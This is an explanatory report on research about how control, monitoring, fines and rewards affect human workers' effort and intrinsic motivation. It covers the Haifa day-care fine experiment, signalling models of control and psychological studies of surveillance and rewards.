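In an experiment published in 2024, Herz and Zihlmann measured those losses in an online job. They hired 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, without telling them they were in a study. Each worker looked at 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, two of which were unreadable, and had to either enter five pieces of information from each picture or mark it as unreadable. Workers received one dollar for about seven minutes' work. The employer told them in advance that it would accept and pay for whatever they submitted, so a worker could have marked all 20 pictures as unreadable and still collected the dollar.

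When the workers had finished, they were offered another dollar for a second set of 20 pictures. For about half of them, chosen at random, nothing else changed. The others learned that a computer would count the pictures they marked as unreadable and that they would not be paid if they marked more than eight.

Workers could easily get around this limit. To save effort, they could mark a picture as readable and type in anything, since nobody checked the entries. Herz and Zihlmann designed it that way so that control would discipline workers as little as possible. This reduced the gain from opportunists to nearly zero, so any fall in output would reflect losses from everyone else.

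Workers without the limit got 0.8 fewer pictures right in the second set than in the first, perhaps because they were tired or bored. Workers with the limit got 1.5 fewer right. The limit therefore reduced output by about 0.7 pictures per worker, or 5.5 percent.

Workers under the limit wrongly skipped about 0.3 fewer readable pictures than the others did, but they made about one more mistake. Attempting pictures they would otherwise have skipped can explain only about 0.3 of the extra mistakes. The remaining 0.7 or so were pictures they would probably have got right without the limit. An employer who looked only at the number of skipped pictures, which she was controlling, would have concluded that the limit worked.

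### Motivated workers and difficult pictures

Every worker did the first set of pictures without any control, so Herz and Zihlmann could see who worked hard without being made to. They classed workers who spent more than the median time on that set as the more motivated half. The limit reduced this group's output by 8.7 percent and had no significant effect on the other half.

Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, since some workers may take longer because they work slowly. Two other measures gave similar but less clear results. Output fell by 9.6 percent among workers who had gone back to the instructions during the first set and by 4.2 percent among those who had not, a difference that was only marginally significant. It fell by 8.9 percent among workers who played or regularly watched lacrosse and by 4.7 percent among the rest, but this difference was not significant.

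The limit made no significant difference on the easiest third of the readable pictures, but it reduced correct answers by 8.3 percent on the middle third and by 20.5 percent on the hardest. The last percentage is large partly because few workers got the hardest pictures right in the first place. The absolute loss on them was 0.26 pictures per worker, slightly less than the 0.3 on the middle third. The percentage still matters to an employer who values difficult cases more than easy ones, such as a laboratory whose staff must notice a rare disease on a slide. Herz and Zihlmann argue that average output may understate the damage for such an employer.

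These results are consistent with the idea that control does the most harm among people who would have worked well without it, but they do not show why. Workers may have resented the limit, but may also have inferred from it that the employer cared about skipped pictures and not much about accuracy.

The results also don't show whether effective control is worthwhile. If the employer had checked a few of the entries and refused to pay for careless ones, the less motivated workers would have had to improve, and total output might well have risen. Herz and Zihlmann expect that even moderately effective control would usually raise performance. They also caution that their workers saw a new rule appear halfway through a job, and such a rule is easier to read as distrust than one in place from the start.

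### When the principal cannot tell agents apart

A principal who knew which agents were opportunists could control them and leave the others alone. In Zurich, controlling only the 25 percent who gave more under control would have raised the average contribution by 2.3 points, whereas controlling everyone lowered it by 5.5. This assumes that neither group would mind the opportunists being singled out.

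The principal usually has to guess how an agent will react to control, and the break-even ratio determines how sure she needs to be. If reactions are like those in Zurich, she should control him only if she thinks he is at least one and a half times as likely to give more under control as to give less. Among agents who react at all, that means a probability of about 60 percent.

Some managers seem to choose in roughly this way. In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau (2017) studied 150 trucks in Liberia and offered their managers free tracking devices for a random selection of them. Managers refused the devices for 35 percent of the selected trucks. They mostly put them on the trucks of drivers who had been slower, had more accidents and broken more rules. Drivers with a device travelled 58 percent faster on average, partly because they took shorter breaks, and had no more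 accidents. The slowest drivers improved the most. Drivers who had already been doing well gained little or no speed and became less likely to follow company rules and take care of their trucks, behaviour the device did not record. They also said that their relationship with the manager had got worse.

According to de Rochambeau, a good driver values the chance to show that he works hard without supervision, and the device takes that chance away. Selective control avoided some of this damage, but it depended on managers who knew their drivers. It was also open to prejudice, because managers tended to monitor drivers from a different county, and county in Liberia plays a role similar to ethnic group. The speed figures come from interviews with drivers and managers, because trucks without a device produced no tracking data for comparison.

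Monitoring can help a principal recognise good agents. After an experiment with tracking devices in Kenyan passenger vehicles, 65 percent of drivers surveyed said the device made their job easier, and many said the owner trusted them more, according to a World Bank blog. A driver whose honest reports look suspicious on a bad day may welcome evidence that he is telling the truth. The same device can therefore give a driver a chance to prove himself or take that chance away, depending on what the owner believed beforehand.

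Employers can also find out more about people before hiring them. In *Screening, Competition, and Job Design*, Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2010) let employers in a laboratory labour market decide how much freedom to give employees and how much of the profit to share with them. Employers in this market used control largely because they did not know whom they were hiring. When they could not screen employees, most did best by allowing little freedom and sharing little or nothing. When they could, giving employees freedom and a substantial share became profitable. Competition made this strategy even more common.

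The control game also leaves out the possibility that an agent will quit. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment with new workers at a Chinese car manufacturer, some of whom received an extra weekly visit from an outside supervisor. Managers rated the work of these workers more highly, perhaps because the visitors gave useful advice, but the workers were also more likely to leave. The visits and replacing those who left cost the firm more than the better work was worth.

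In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when a German bakery chain removed some of its controls. They asked staff which checklists took the most time for the least benefit, and the chain then dropped two of the worst in a random half of its shops. Sales rose, far fewer shop managers quit, and measurable problems in the shops did not increase. Since the staff also had more time to serve customers, we cannot say how much of the gain came from better morale. The chain also dropped only checklists that employees had picked out as useless, so the study provides little evidence about removing ones they thought worth keeping.

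The break-even calculation depends on who leaves. If reciprocators leave because they dislike being supervised, the remaining workforce has a larger share of opportunists and needs more control, whereas if opportunists leave because they can no longer shirk, it needs less. Either could cause a rise in quits. Applications are similarly ambiguous, because a job advertised as free of supervision appeals both to people who want to do it well in their own way and to people who want to avoid the work.

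## The Haifa day-care fine and control as a signal

Herz and Zihlmann's online workers may have taken the new limit as a hint about what their employer wanted. A similar inference may explain the best-known case of a sanction that backfired, a fine for parents who picked up their children late from day care.

### The fine and its removal

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child without extra pay. The contract that parents signed did not mention lateness. Parents rarely arrived after 4:30.

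For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The centres added the fine to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner rather than the teacher. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or a parking fine of 75. At the start of week 17 the centres cancelled it without giving a reason. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

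The averages below come from the weekly counts for each centre.

| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (first month of the fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (rest of the fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness gradually more than doubled. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals, and the other four also had few that week. Over the next three weeks, the average at the six centres rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2. It then hardly changed, even after the fine was removed. Most parents still came on time on most days. About one collection in twenty was late before the fine, and about one in nine afterwards.

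The sample was small, with only ten centres in one part of one city after the researchers dropped two others with incomplete records, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. Lateness rose at all six centres with the fine, and by more at each of them than at any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, the probability that a random draw would select exactly the six centres with the largest increases would be 1 in 210.

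How far the result extends is less clear. The fine was low, and because it was flat, it gave parents who had already missed ten past four no further reason to hurry. A parent who came half an hour late paid the equivalent of 20 shekels an hour, roughly what a baby-sitter charged. The published counts record how often parents came late but not how late they were. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine increases lateness, and they expect a large enough one to reduce it. They mention American centres that charge a high fee in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents, though they call this casual observation.

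### A price or a piece of news

The study's title comes from one explanation of the result. According to this explanation, parents felt they should not take advantage of a teacher who waited with their child as a favour, but once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this explanation "intuitively powerful" in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Gneezy and Rustichini's earlier experiment with payments gives it some support, since a small bonus led to worse work than no bonus, as if the payment had turned a service into a poorly paid job.

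The removal of the fine is a problem for this explanation. Without a price, the teachers' waiting was a favour again, so parents should have gone back to using it sparingly, but they did not. To explain this, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a rule that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has been one. They concede that using three social norms to explain three facts is not very satisfying. The old sense of duty might have returned later, but the study ended four weeks after the fine was cancelled.

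Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents have no sense of duty. Suppose a day-care owner is either strict or mild. A strict owner can expel a child whose parents are late too often, while a mild one can at most charge a fine. Parents do not know which type the owner is, so they keep their lateness low enough that neither type would act. If she introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild, because a strict owner would have expelled a child. The fine is less than the extra time is worth to them, so they come late whenever it suits them. When she withdraws the fine, they still know that she is mild, so they keep coming late.

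This explains the persistence without any extra assumption. It also fits the gradual rise, since parents would have tested step by step whether anything worse than a fine was coming. Its weakness is that no owner in the model would introduce a fine at parents' initial level of lateness. In Haifa the researchers decided to introduce the fine, although parents did not know this.

Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that their data cannot show which explanation is right, but the two lead to different advice. If parents treated the fine as a price, an owner should either not charge for lateness or charge a lot. If parents treated the fine as information about the owner, she could keep it small as long as she also announced that families who were repeatedly late would lose their place.

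Economists call an action a signal when others infer from it what the actor knows or believes. Several have used this idea to explain why control can reduce effort even when it does the agent little direct harm. Their models differ in what the agent does not know.

### Bad news about the task

In Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the principal knows more than the agent about the task or about his ability. A teacher knows how hard a course is, and a manager has seen many people attempt the same assignment. The agent has only a rough impression of his own. He does the task if

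θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ

where θ is the probability of success, V is what success is worth to him, b is a bonus for succeeding, and ĉ is his estimate of how unpleasant the work will be. In standard theory a bonus affects only the left-hand side. Here it also affects the right-hand side, in three steps:

1. A principal who knows that the task is unpleasant suspects that the agent has heard something bad about it, and worries that he will refuse.
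2. She therefore offers a larger bonus than a principal who knows that the task is pleasant.
3. The agent understands this, so a larger bonus raises his estimate of the unpleasantness.

The bonus still makes the agent more likely to do the task now, though by less than if he had learned nothing from it. Once the bonus is gone, he is less willing to do the task because he still has a low opinion of it. Similarly, if the principal knows more about the agent's ability than he does, he takes a large bonus as a sign that she doubts him.

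Bénabou and Tirole extend the argument to punishment. A parent who threatens a severe penalty for smoking reveals a fear that the child will enjoy it. While the parent is watching, the threat deters the child more than this information tempts him. If the child knows that nobody can catch him, the penalty no longer deters him, but the information still tempts him, so the threat makes him more likely to smoke. A supervisor's threats could similarly improve the work she inspects while making her employees' other work worse.

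A principal does best to withhold an incentive when the agent starts out confident, because offering one would undermine that confidence. In a version of the model with two levels of ability, she offers an able agent no bonus. She sometimes also withholds the bonus from a less able agent to hide her doubts about him, and she does this more often when he starts out more confident.

Two conditions must hold for this to happen. The agent must know less than the principal about something that matters to the agent, which is more likely in education or a new occupation than in a standardized job. The principal must also be more inclined to use incentives when the principal's information is unfavorable. If managers closely supervised only the projects they considered most promising, employees would take supervision as a good sign.

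The first condition rules out this explanation for two cases in this report. Parents in Haifa knew better than the owner how inconvenient it was to arrive on time. An agent in the control game knows exactly what each point costs him, so he cannot learn anything about the task from a minimum of 10.

Bénabou and Tirole also warn that comparing agents with strong and weak incentives can make incentives appear to reduce effort when they in fact raise it, because principals offer the strongest incentives to the agents who would otherwise do least. Liberian managers, for example, put tracking devices mainly on slow drivers' trucks, which would have misled anyone making this comparison if de Rochambeau had not offered the devices at random.

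### Bad news about other people

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, proposed a model that does fit the control game, because its agent is uncertain about other agents. Some agents are always selfish and some are always fair. Conformists behave fairly only if they believe that most of those with fixed convictions are fair. An employer has seen many employees, so she knows better than a new recruit how many are fair. Sliwka cites the American fund-raising company, whose head office knew from calling donors how often callers cheated.

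If the principal leaves agents free, a conformist therefore concludes that most people can be trusted, and he behaves fairly. If she controls them, he concludes that most people are selfish, and he becomes selfish too.

The following numbers are illustrative and assume the control game with a minimum of 10. Fair agents give 40 points whether or not the principal controls them. Selfish agents give 0 when free and 10 under control. Each of two principals has 100 agents, including 10 conformists. The optimist knows that 70 of her agents are fair and 20 selfish, while the pessimist knows that 20 of hers are fair and 70 selfish. The table shows the total points agents give if conformists take freedom as good news and control as bad news.

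| Principal | Leaves agents free | Controls agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 × 40 = 3,200 | 70 × 40 + 30 × 10 = 3,100 |
| Pessimist | 30 × 40 = 1,200 | 20 × 40 + 80 × 10 = 1,600 |

The optimist earns more by not controlling. She loses 10 points from each of her 20 selfish agents but gains 30 from each of the 10 conformists. The pessimist would gain the same 300 points from conformists by pretending to be an optimist, but she would lose 700 from her selfish agents, so she controls. Conformists are therefore right to take freedom as a sign that the principal is an optimist.

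The signal fails with other proportions. If there were only 5 conformists, an optimist with 20 selfish agents would gain 150 points by trusting and lose 200, so she too would control. If there were 30, even a pessimist with 60 selfish agents would gain 900 by trusting and lose 600. Every principal would then trust her agents, and conformists would learn nothing from being trusted. An optimist can still signal her belief by also raising the fixed wage, because a pessimist would find it too expensive to both trust and raise pay.

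The example also shows the mistake that Bénabou and Tirole describe. Control raises the average contribution of the pessimist's agents from 12 points to 16. But the optimist's free agents give 32 on average, so comparing the two groups makes control seem to halve contributions.

Sliwka's model explains why people who are not hurt or offended might give less under control, even in an anonymous experiment. But it does not fit the Zurich results well. If the majority who gave less when controlled were all conformists, every principal in the illustration would earn more by leaving agents free, and agents could no longer infer anything from being left free. The model could still fit the results if principals badly underestimate how many conformists there are, which is possible in a game that none of them has played before.

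Sliwka also considers what happens when agents can leave. If conformists look only to their own colleagues and control drives away enough selfish agents, fair agents become the majority in the firm and the conformists follow them, so control improves the norm. This depends on the fair agents staying, and the evidence on resignations does not settle whether they do.

### A principal worth impressing

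People want others to think well of them, but they care more about some people's opinions than others'. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008) built on this observation in *Pride and Prejudice*. In their model, the principal knows what sort of person she is, but the agent has to infer it from how she treats him. If she controls him or offers him a bonus scheme, he takes this as a sign that she is not worth impressing and stops making the extra effort he had hoped would earn her respect.

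On this account, a principal stands to lose the most by controlling agents who work largely for her good opinion, and little by controlling those who work only for money. Ellingsen and Johannesson use the same idea to explain why people work hard for employers who pay well unconditionally or are devoted to a mission.

Sliwka doubts that esteem can explain the control game, because the players never learn who their partners are. He adds that a principal in an anonymous game cannot distrust a particular agent, only the participants in general. The objection is reasonable, but people may care what a stranger thinks of them even if the stranger never learns their name. Esteem would also explain the difference Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found between the laboratory and the internet, but so would several other feelings that weaken with distance.

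### Why reciprocity is not enough

The simpler and more obvious alternative to all three models, that agents repay kindness with kindness and that leaving someone free is kind, is self-defeating in simple models of reciprocity.

In these models, a principal is kind if she intends to make the agent better off. Suppose that every agent in the control game gives 30 points when left free and 10 when the principal sets a minimum of 10, and that everyone knows this. A principal who leaves her agent free then expects him to keep 90 points instead of 110, and expects to earn 40 more herself. Because she is acting for her own profit at his expense, he has nothing to be grateful for and so no reason to give 30.

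In *Intention-based reciprocity and the hidden costs of control*, von Siemens (2013) solves this by assuming that people differ in how inclined they are to reciprocate, and that the principal cannot tell them apart. A principal who leaves an agent free then takes a risk, since he may give nothing. If, again as an illustration, only one agent in four gives 30 when free and the other three give nothing, the principal expects 7.5 points per agent without control instead of 10 with it. Agents as a group keep more, so a reciprocator can regard her restraint as kind and give 30 in return.

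Control has a hidden cost in this example because each reciprocator gives 20 points less when controlled. The principal still receives more on average by controlling, so control does not backfire. Most replications of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also found a hidden cost that was too small to make control backfire.

Private information plays a different role here than in the signalling models. The reciprocator responds to a risk that the principal accepted because she did not know his type. He learns nothing new about the task, other people or her character.

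### When control reveals nothing

In each of these models, the agent reacts to the fact that the principal could have left him free but chose, based on what she knew or believed, to control him. Control should therefore do little harm when she had no choice, or when he learns nothing new from her decision.

The high contributions under Falk and Kosfeld's fixed minimum support this prediction and count against loss of autonomy as the main cause. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* extends the finding to a game between a principal, an agent and an investor. The principal and the agent had the same financial interests, and control meant limiting how generously the agent could repay the investor. Control still had hidden costs, but they were smaller when it came through impersonal rules.

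Many employers try to avoid offence by applying a rule to everyone. The models differ on whether this works. A rule for the whole staff should not damage an employee's confidence in himself, because it isn't based on his individual ability. But conformists in Sliwka's model react to what the employer thinks of people in general, which they can infer from a rule she chose for everybody. A rule imposed by an insurer or a law would help more with conformists, because it would not reflect what the employer had learned about her staff.

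Experiments that let a principal choose whether to threaten a fine are a closer test of control as a signal. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) uses a game in which the principal sends money to the agent, the experimenters triple it, and the agent decides how much to return. The principal says beforehand how much she wants back. In one version she can also threaten to fine the agent if he returns less. Agents returned most to principals who could have threatened a fine and chose not to.

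Threatened sanctions destroyed cooperation almost completely when they revealed greed, but did no damage when agents considered them fair. Sliwka's model does not predict this difference on its own, because a threatened fine shows that the principal doubts people will return the money, regardless of whether she asks for a modest share or nearly all of it. Reciprocity can explain the difference because a greedy principal is unkind, and esteem can explain it because agents have little reason to want her good opinion.

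In 2004, Ernst Fehr and John List published a similar experiment with chief executives as well as students. The threat of a fine made both groups less trustworthy. Both were more trustworthy when the principal could have threatened a fine but did not than when no fine was available. This would be expected if restraint is a signal, because a principal who cannot punish cannot show trust by choosing not to. Most principals in both groups used the threat anyway, though executives used it less often.

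None of these experiments shows whether agents respond to the principal's information or only to her attitude. Sliwka and Anastasia Danilov separated the two in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013). Before choosing a contract, some principals learned how other agents had behaved in the past, and others did not. When the principal chose a fixed wage, which leaves the agent free to shirk, agents worked nearly 50 percent harder if she had this information. A principal who chooses a fixed wage shows trust in either case, but only an informed one reveals something about how other people behave. This is good evidence that agents draw the inference Sliwka had described, at least from an act of trust, but it does not show that they draw an equally strong one from an act of control.

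Sliwka points out that his explanation should matter less in firms where employees can already see how hard their colleagues work, because they have less to learn from a signal. He suggests that experiments find crowding out so often because the situation is new to participants, who are unsure how people are supposed to behave.

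## Surveillance and puzzles: controlling and informational oversight

In the signalling models, control changes what agents believe about the principal, the task or other people. Psychologists began with how control affects a person's interest in the work itself. According to their cognitive evaluation theory, the same inspection can weaken or strengthen that interest. Oversight is controlling if people experience it as pressure to behave in a set way, and informational if they experience it as useful feedback on their competence.

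### Deci's puzzles

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Edward Deci's 1971 experiment with Soma puzzles, in which people fit blocks together to match a pictured figure. Twenty-four participants came for three sessions on different days. One group solved puzzles without pay in all three. The other earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then heard in the third that there was no money left to pay them.

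In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do something else, while an observer secretly recorded how many seconds they spent on the puzzles. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure, the time people spend on a task when they are alone, have other things to do and gain nothing by continuing.

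Behaviourists, who dominated psychology at the time, expected people to return to their old level of activity once a reward stopped. Deci predicted that they would fall below it. The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles in the last session than in the first, and its time also fell relative to the unpaid group's, but the difference was only marginally significant. Ryan and his coauthors, who work in the tradition Deci founded, concede that the study was far too small by modern standards. Some of the paid participants may also have been disappointed that the money had run out.

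Nobody pays or checks during the eight minutes, so the disciplining effect is zero by design. This leaves only the crowding effect, which is hard to see while an incentive is in force. Because the measure excludes the disciplining effect, it cannot show whether a principal gains or loses overall.

Deci published two more experiments in the same article. In the first, two four-person teams wrote headlines for a student newspaper, and one team received 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team hardly improved, while the other kept getting faster. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, but someone who enjoys writing headlines might well take longer over them. With only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could also explain the result.

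The other experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money. Participants heard that they had done very well, or that a puzzle they had failed was a hard one and they had been making good progress. Their interest held steady, while interest declined in the group that received no praise. Deci's original article, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), says in its abstract only that motivation "tended to" fall with money and rise with praise. Other psychologists soon criticised his methods, including Calder (1975) in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*.

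### Autonomy and competence

The different effects of money and praise became the basis of cognitive evaluation theory, which has three main propositions.

1. Autonomy: people lose intrinsic motivation when something makes them see the cause of their behaviour as outside themselves, and gain it when they see themselves as the cause. The psychologist Richard de Charms had described this as the difference between feeling like a pawn and feeling like an "origin".
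2. Competence: people gain intrinsic motivation when something makes them feel more capable, provided that they also feel the action is their own, and lose it when something makes them feel incapable.
3. Most rewards, rules and inspections affect both feelings. The net result depends on whether the pressure or the feedback is more prominent to the person concerned.

Deci and Richard Ryan later made this part of a broader account, self-determination theory, which treats autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to other people) as basic psychological needs.

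Suppose that every evening a homeowner photographs the walls her painter is working on. He may take the photographs as a demand to prove that he sanded, or he may use them to see where the old paint still shows through. The theory predicts opposite effects on his motivation in the two cases. It has the same weakness as Frey's equation, because a researcher who already knows the result can always call the photographs controlling or informational to match it, so a fair test has to choose the label before the result is known.

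In Ryan's 1982 study, *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere*, 128 undergraduates searched drawings for hidden figures. Half received informational feedback, which was simply about how they had done. The other half received controlling feedback, which put pressure on them, for instance by referring to what they should do. In each half, some participants gave themselves the feedback and others got it from the experimenter. Afterwards Ryan left them alone with more puzzles and some magazines. Controlling feedback reduced their intrinsic motivation whether it came from the experimenter or from themselves. People can therefore feel controlled without an overseer if they pressure themselves to meet a standard.

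Autonomy may matter for whether people want to continue a task, which Deci and Ryan measured, but hardly at all for how generous they are to another person, which Falk and Kosfeld measured. That would account for the apparent conflict between these findings and those from the control game, where lost autonomy explained little and the principal's choice explained a lot. Giving away points is also not an interesting activity, so a minimum of 10 could not reduce anyone's interest in it.

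### Being watched

Mark Lepper and David Greene's *Turning play into work* (1975) reports the best-known experiment on surveillance. Eighty children aged four and five each solved six puzzles in individual sessions. Some expected to earn a chance to play with very attractive toys, and others received the same reward as a surprise. Lepper and Greene also told some children that they would be watched from time to time through a television camera.

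*Effects of Surveillance on Intrinsic Motivation* (Rajala, 1976) describes an experiment that varied how often children were watched while working on six puzzles. Researchers observed one group during four of the puzzles and another during only one, and pointed the camera away from the remaining children. Later, in an ordinary classroom session, the children who had been under surveillance played with the puzzles significantly less than the others. Those observed during one puzzle lost as much interest as those observed during four.

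If that holds generally, a supervisor who cuts inspections by three quarters may not restore any of the workers' interest in their work, because people react to being inspected at all. But the experiment is too small to establish this. It divided 80 children among two kinds of reward and three levels of surveillance, which left about 13 in each group, and groups that small could easily fail to show a moderate difference between frequent and rare watching.

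Lepper and Greene explained their results by attribution, which is how people work out the causes of behaviour, including their own. A child who solves puzzles for fun concludes that she likes puzzles. If a camera is pointing at her, she may decide instead that she worked on them because an adult was watching. This differs slightly from Deci's account, in which the child dislikes feeling like a pawn, but both predict that she will play with the puzzles less afterwards.

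For his master's thesis, Rajala tried to repeat the finding with a different task. His subjects built models while a person, a camera, or no one watched them, and then waited with the materials still at hand. Those who had been watched spent less time building during the wait, and it made no difference whether a person or a camera had watched them. Rajala also reports that in a 1972 experiment by Deci, threatening to punish people for failing to solve puzzles reduced the time they later chose to spend on the puzzles.

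In a 1985 experiment, Plant and Ryan had undergraduates work on an interesting task, some of them in front of a video camera. Those who worked in front of the camera showed less interest in the task afterwards. Interest was also lower among students who had scored high on public self-consciousness, the habit of thinking about how one appears to others. This suggests that a camera reduces interest partly by making people think about themselves as others might see them, and that some people do this even without a camera. The finding about self-consciousness is a correlation, however, so highly self-conscious students may have differed in other ways as well.

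None of these experiments shows that people worked worse while someone was watching. Earlier research suggests that the immediate effect of being watched depends on the task. Rajala summarizes a 1965 review in which Robert Zajonc concluded that an audience improves performance on well-practised tasks and hinders people who are learning something new. An experienced painter might therefore sand faster on camera but be less inclined to work carefully once the camera is gone.

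### The same limit in different words

Many jobs need rules that workers would not have chosen. In 1984, Richard Koestner and colleagues tested whether it matters how an adult states such a rule to children. They asked children in the first two years of primary school to paint a picture. Some could paint without restrictions. The others had to keep the materials tidy and heard this rule in one of two versions. In the controlling version, the adult told them to be good children and not make a mess. In the informational version, the adult acknowledged that splashing paint about can be fun, but explained that other children would need the materials and the room.

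The children who heard the controlling version later chose to paint for less time and produced less creative pictures than those who heard the informational version. The informational group did about as well as children given no limit. Since both groups had the same rule, the loss came from how the adult presented the rule.

Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson ran a similar experiment on surveillance in 1993. Participants worked on an interesting task while being observed, and were given different reasons for the observation. Those told that the observer wanted to check that they were following instructions, or to evaluate their performance, later showed less interest in the task than people who had no observer. Those told that the observer was merely curious did not lose interest. Participants were watched in the same way in each case, so being watched cannot explain the difference.

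Economists found something similar with the control game and with threatened fines, where agents reacted to the intention they saw behind the control. But the outcome was different in Enzle and Anderson's experiment, where a suspicious watcher reduced people's interest in an activity rather than their generosity towards the watcher.

The result is of limited use to employers. They usually do want to check compliance or evaluate performance, so they cannot honestly claim to be merely curious. The result also comes from short, low-stakes sessions in which participants had no reason to doubt the explanation. Employees who have seen a colleague disciplined on the basis of a recording may not believe an employer who says the cameras are for training.

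### The dispute over rewards

There are few experiments on surveillance. Most of the evidence for cognitive evaluation theory concerns rewards, and psychologists have argued for decades about how to interpret it.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments that compared people who received a reward with people who did not. They concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall and that praise increases it. They found a harmful effect, which they called minimal, only when people expected a tangible reward and received it simply for doing a task.

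Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* and reached a different conclusion. The figures below are differences, in standard deviations, between people with and without the reward.

| What people received | Effect on free-choice time | Effect on interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
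| A reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.36 is moderate. If free-choice time followed a bell curve, about 64 percent of unrewarded people would persist longer than the average rewarded person, compared with 50 percent if rewards made no difference. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

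The two teams disagreed partly about which experiments belong together. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan call the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. One of their main objections was that Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks. People have little intrinsic motivation for a dull task, so a reward cannot reduce it much, and combining dull tasks with interesting ones hides the loss on the latter.

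Cameron and Pierce separated dull tasks from interesting ones in a new analysis with Katherine Banko, also published in 2001. They found that rewards raised free-choice time on dull tasks, but that tangible rewards lowered it on interesting tasks if the rewards were expected and not closely tied to performance. They still rejected the idea that rewards are generally harmful. By then the argument was more about how many real situations resemble the experiments that produce the effect than about whether it exists. For an employer, that depends on how much of the work her staff would find interesting without pay.

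The table also shows that rewards reduced free-choice time much more than they reduced the interest people reported. Perhaps people do not notice small changes in their own interest, or perhaps free-choice time measures something besides interest. *Ego-involved persistence*, which describes three experiments by Ryan, Koestner and Deci, shows that the second explanation can be true. People who feel that a task tests their worth may continue it in their free time to prove themselves, without enjoying it. A manager could likewise mistake employees' choice to work late for interest in the work.

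Rewards and surveillance also differ enough that it is risky to use one as evidence about the other. A reward gives people something they want and may leave them feeling compensated when it ends, while surveillance gives them nothing and may make them anxious or ashamed. The theory treats both as possible sources of pressure, and the few experiments on surveillance found effects in the same direction as those on rewards. There are far too few of these experiments to compile a comparable table for cameras and inspections.

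### After the eight minutes

A free-choice period usually lasts a few minutes and follows soon after the reward. In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017), Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky followed people's choices for longer after a temporary payment ended. Engagement fell at once, as Deci would have predicted, but then returned to its original level or higher. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people wanted a break after working hard for the money and had not lost interest in the task.

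This seriously challenges Deci's interpretation of his first experiment, since his participants worked for pay in one session and he measured their interest in the next. It is less of a problem for Lepper and Greene's results, because the children played with the puzzles in class some time after the session with the camera, by which time any need for rest should have passed. A brief drop right after control or payment stops, like the one among the blood donors in *Rewarding Altruism*, is weak evidence of a lasting loss of motivation.

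A drop in interest matters to a principal only if it affects the work. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 183 samples with more than 200,000 people, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford found that people with more intrinsic motivation performed better, even when incentives were present. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. But intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives were tied directly to performance than when they were tied loosely.

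Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. This fits the painter's case, in which the owner can count the walls but cannot see the sanding. Most of these data are correlational, so they do not show that reducing someone's interest would lower the quality of their work by a given amount. People may also come to like tasks that they do well. Still, an employer who needs both quantity and quality has reason to care about both incentives and interest, which can coexist.

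### Controlling words in a pandemic

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports the largest experiment on controlling and informational communication, which took place in 2020 and involved 25,718 people in 89 countries. About a third read a controlling message, which used forceful language and shame. Another third read an autonomy-supportive message, which acknowledged how hard distancing was, gave reasons for it and left people some choice about how to do it. The rest read no message.

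The researchers published their hypotheses in advance. They also decided beforehand to ignore any effect not clearly larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

| Average rating | Controlling message | No message | Autonomy-supportive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pressured by others | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.46 |
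| Motivation from guilt or fear of disapproval | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Feelings of defiance | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Intention to keep distance next week | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

Readers noticed the difference in tone between the two messages. The controlling message raised motivation from guilt or fear of disapproval by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no message. The autonomy-supportive message also raised it, and the gap between the two messages was too small to count under the researchers' own rule. The controlling message did not make people more defiant than no message did, while the autonomy-supportive message made them slightly less defiant, by about 0.16 standard deviations.

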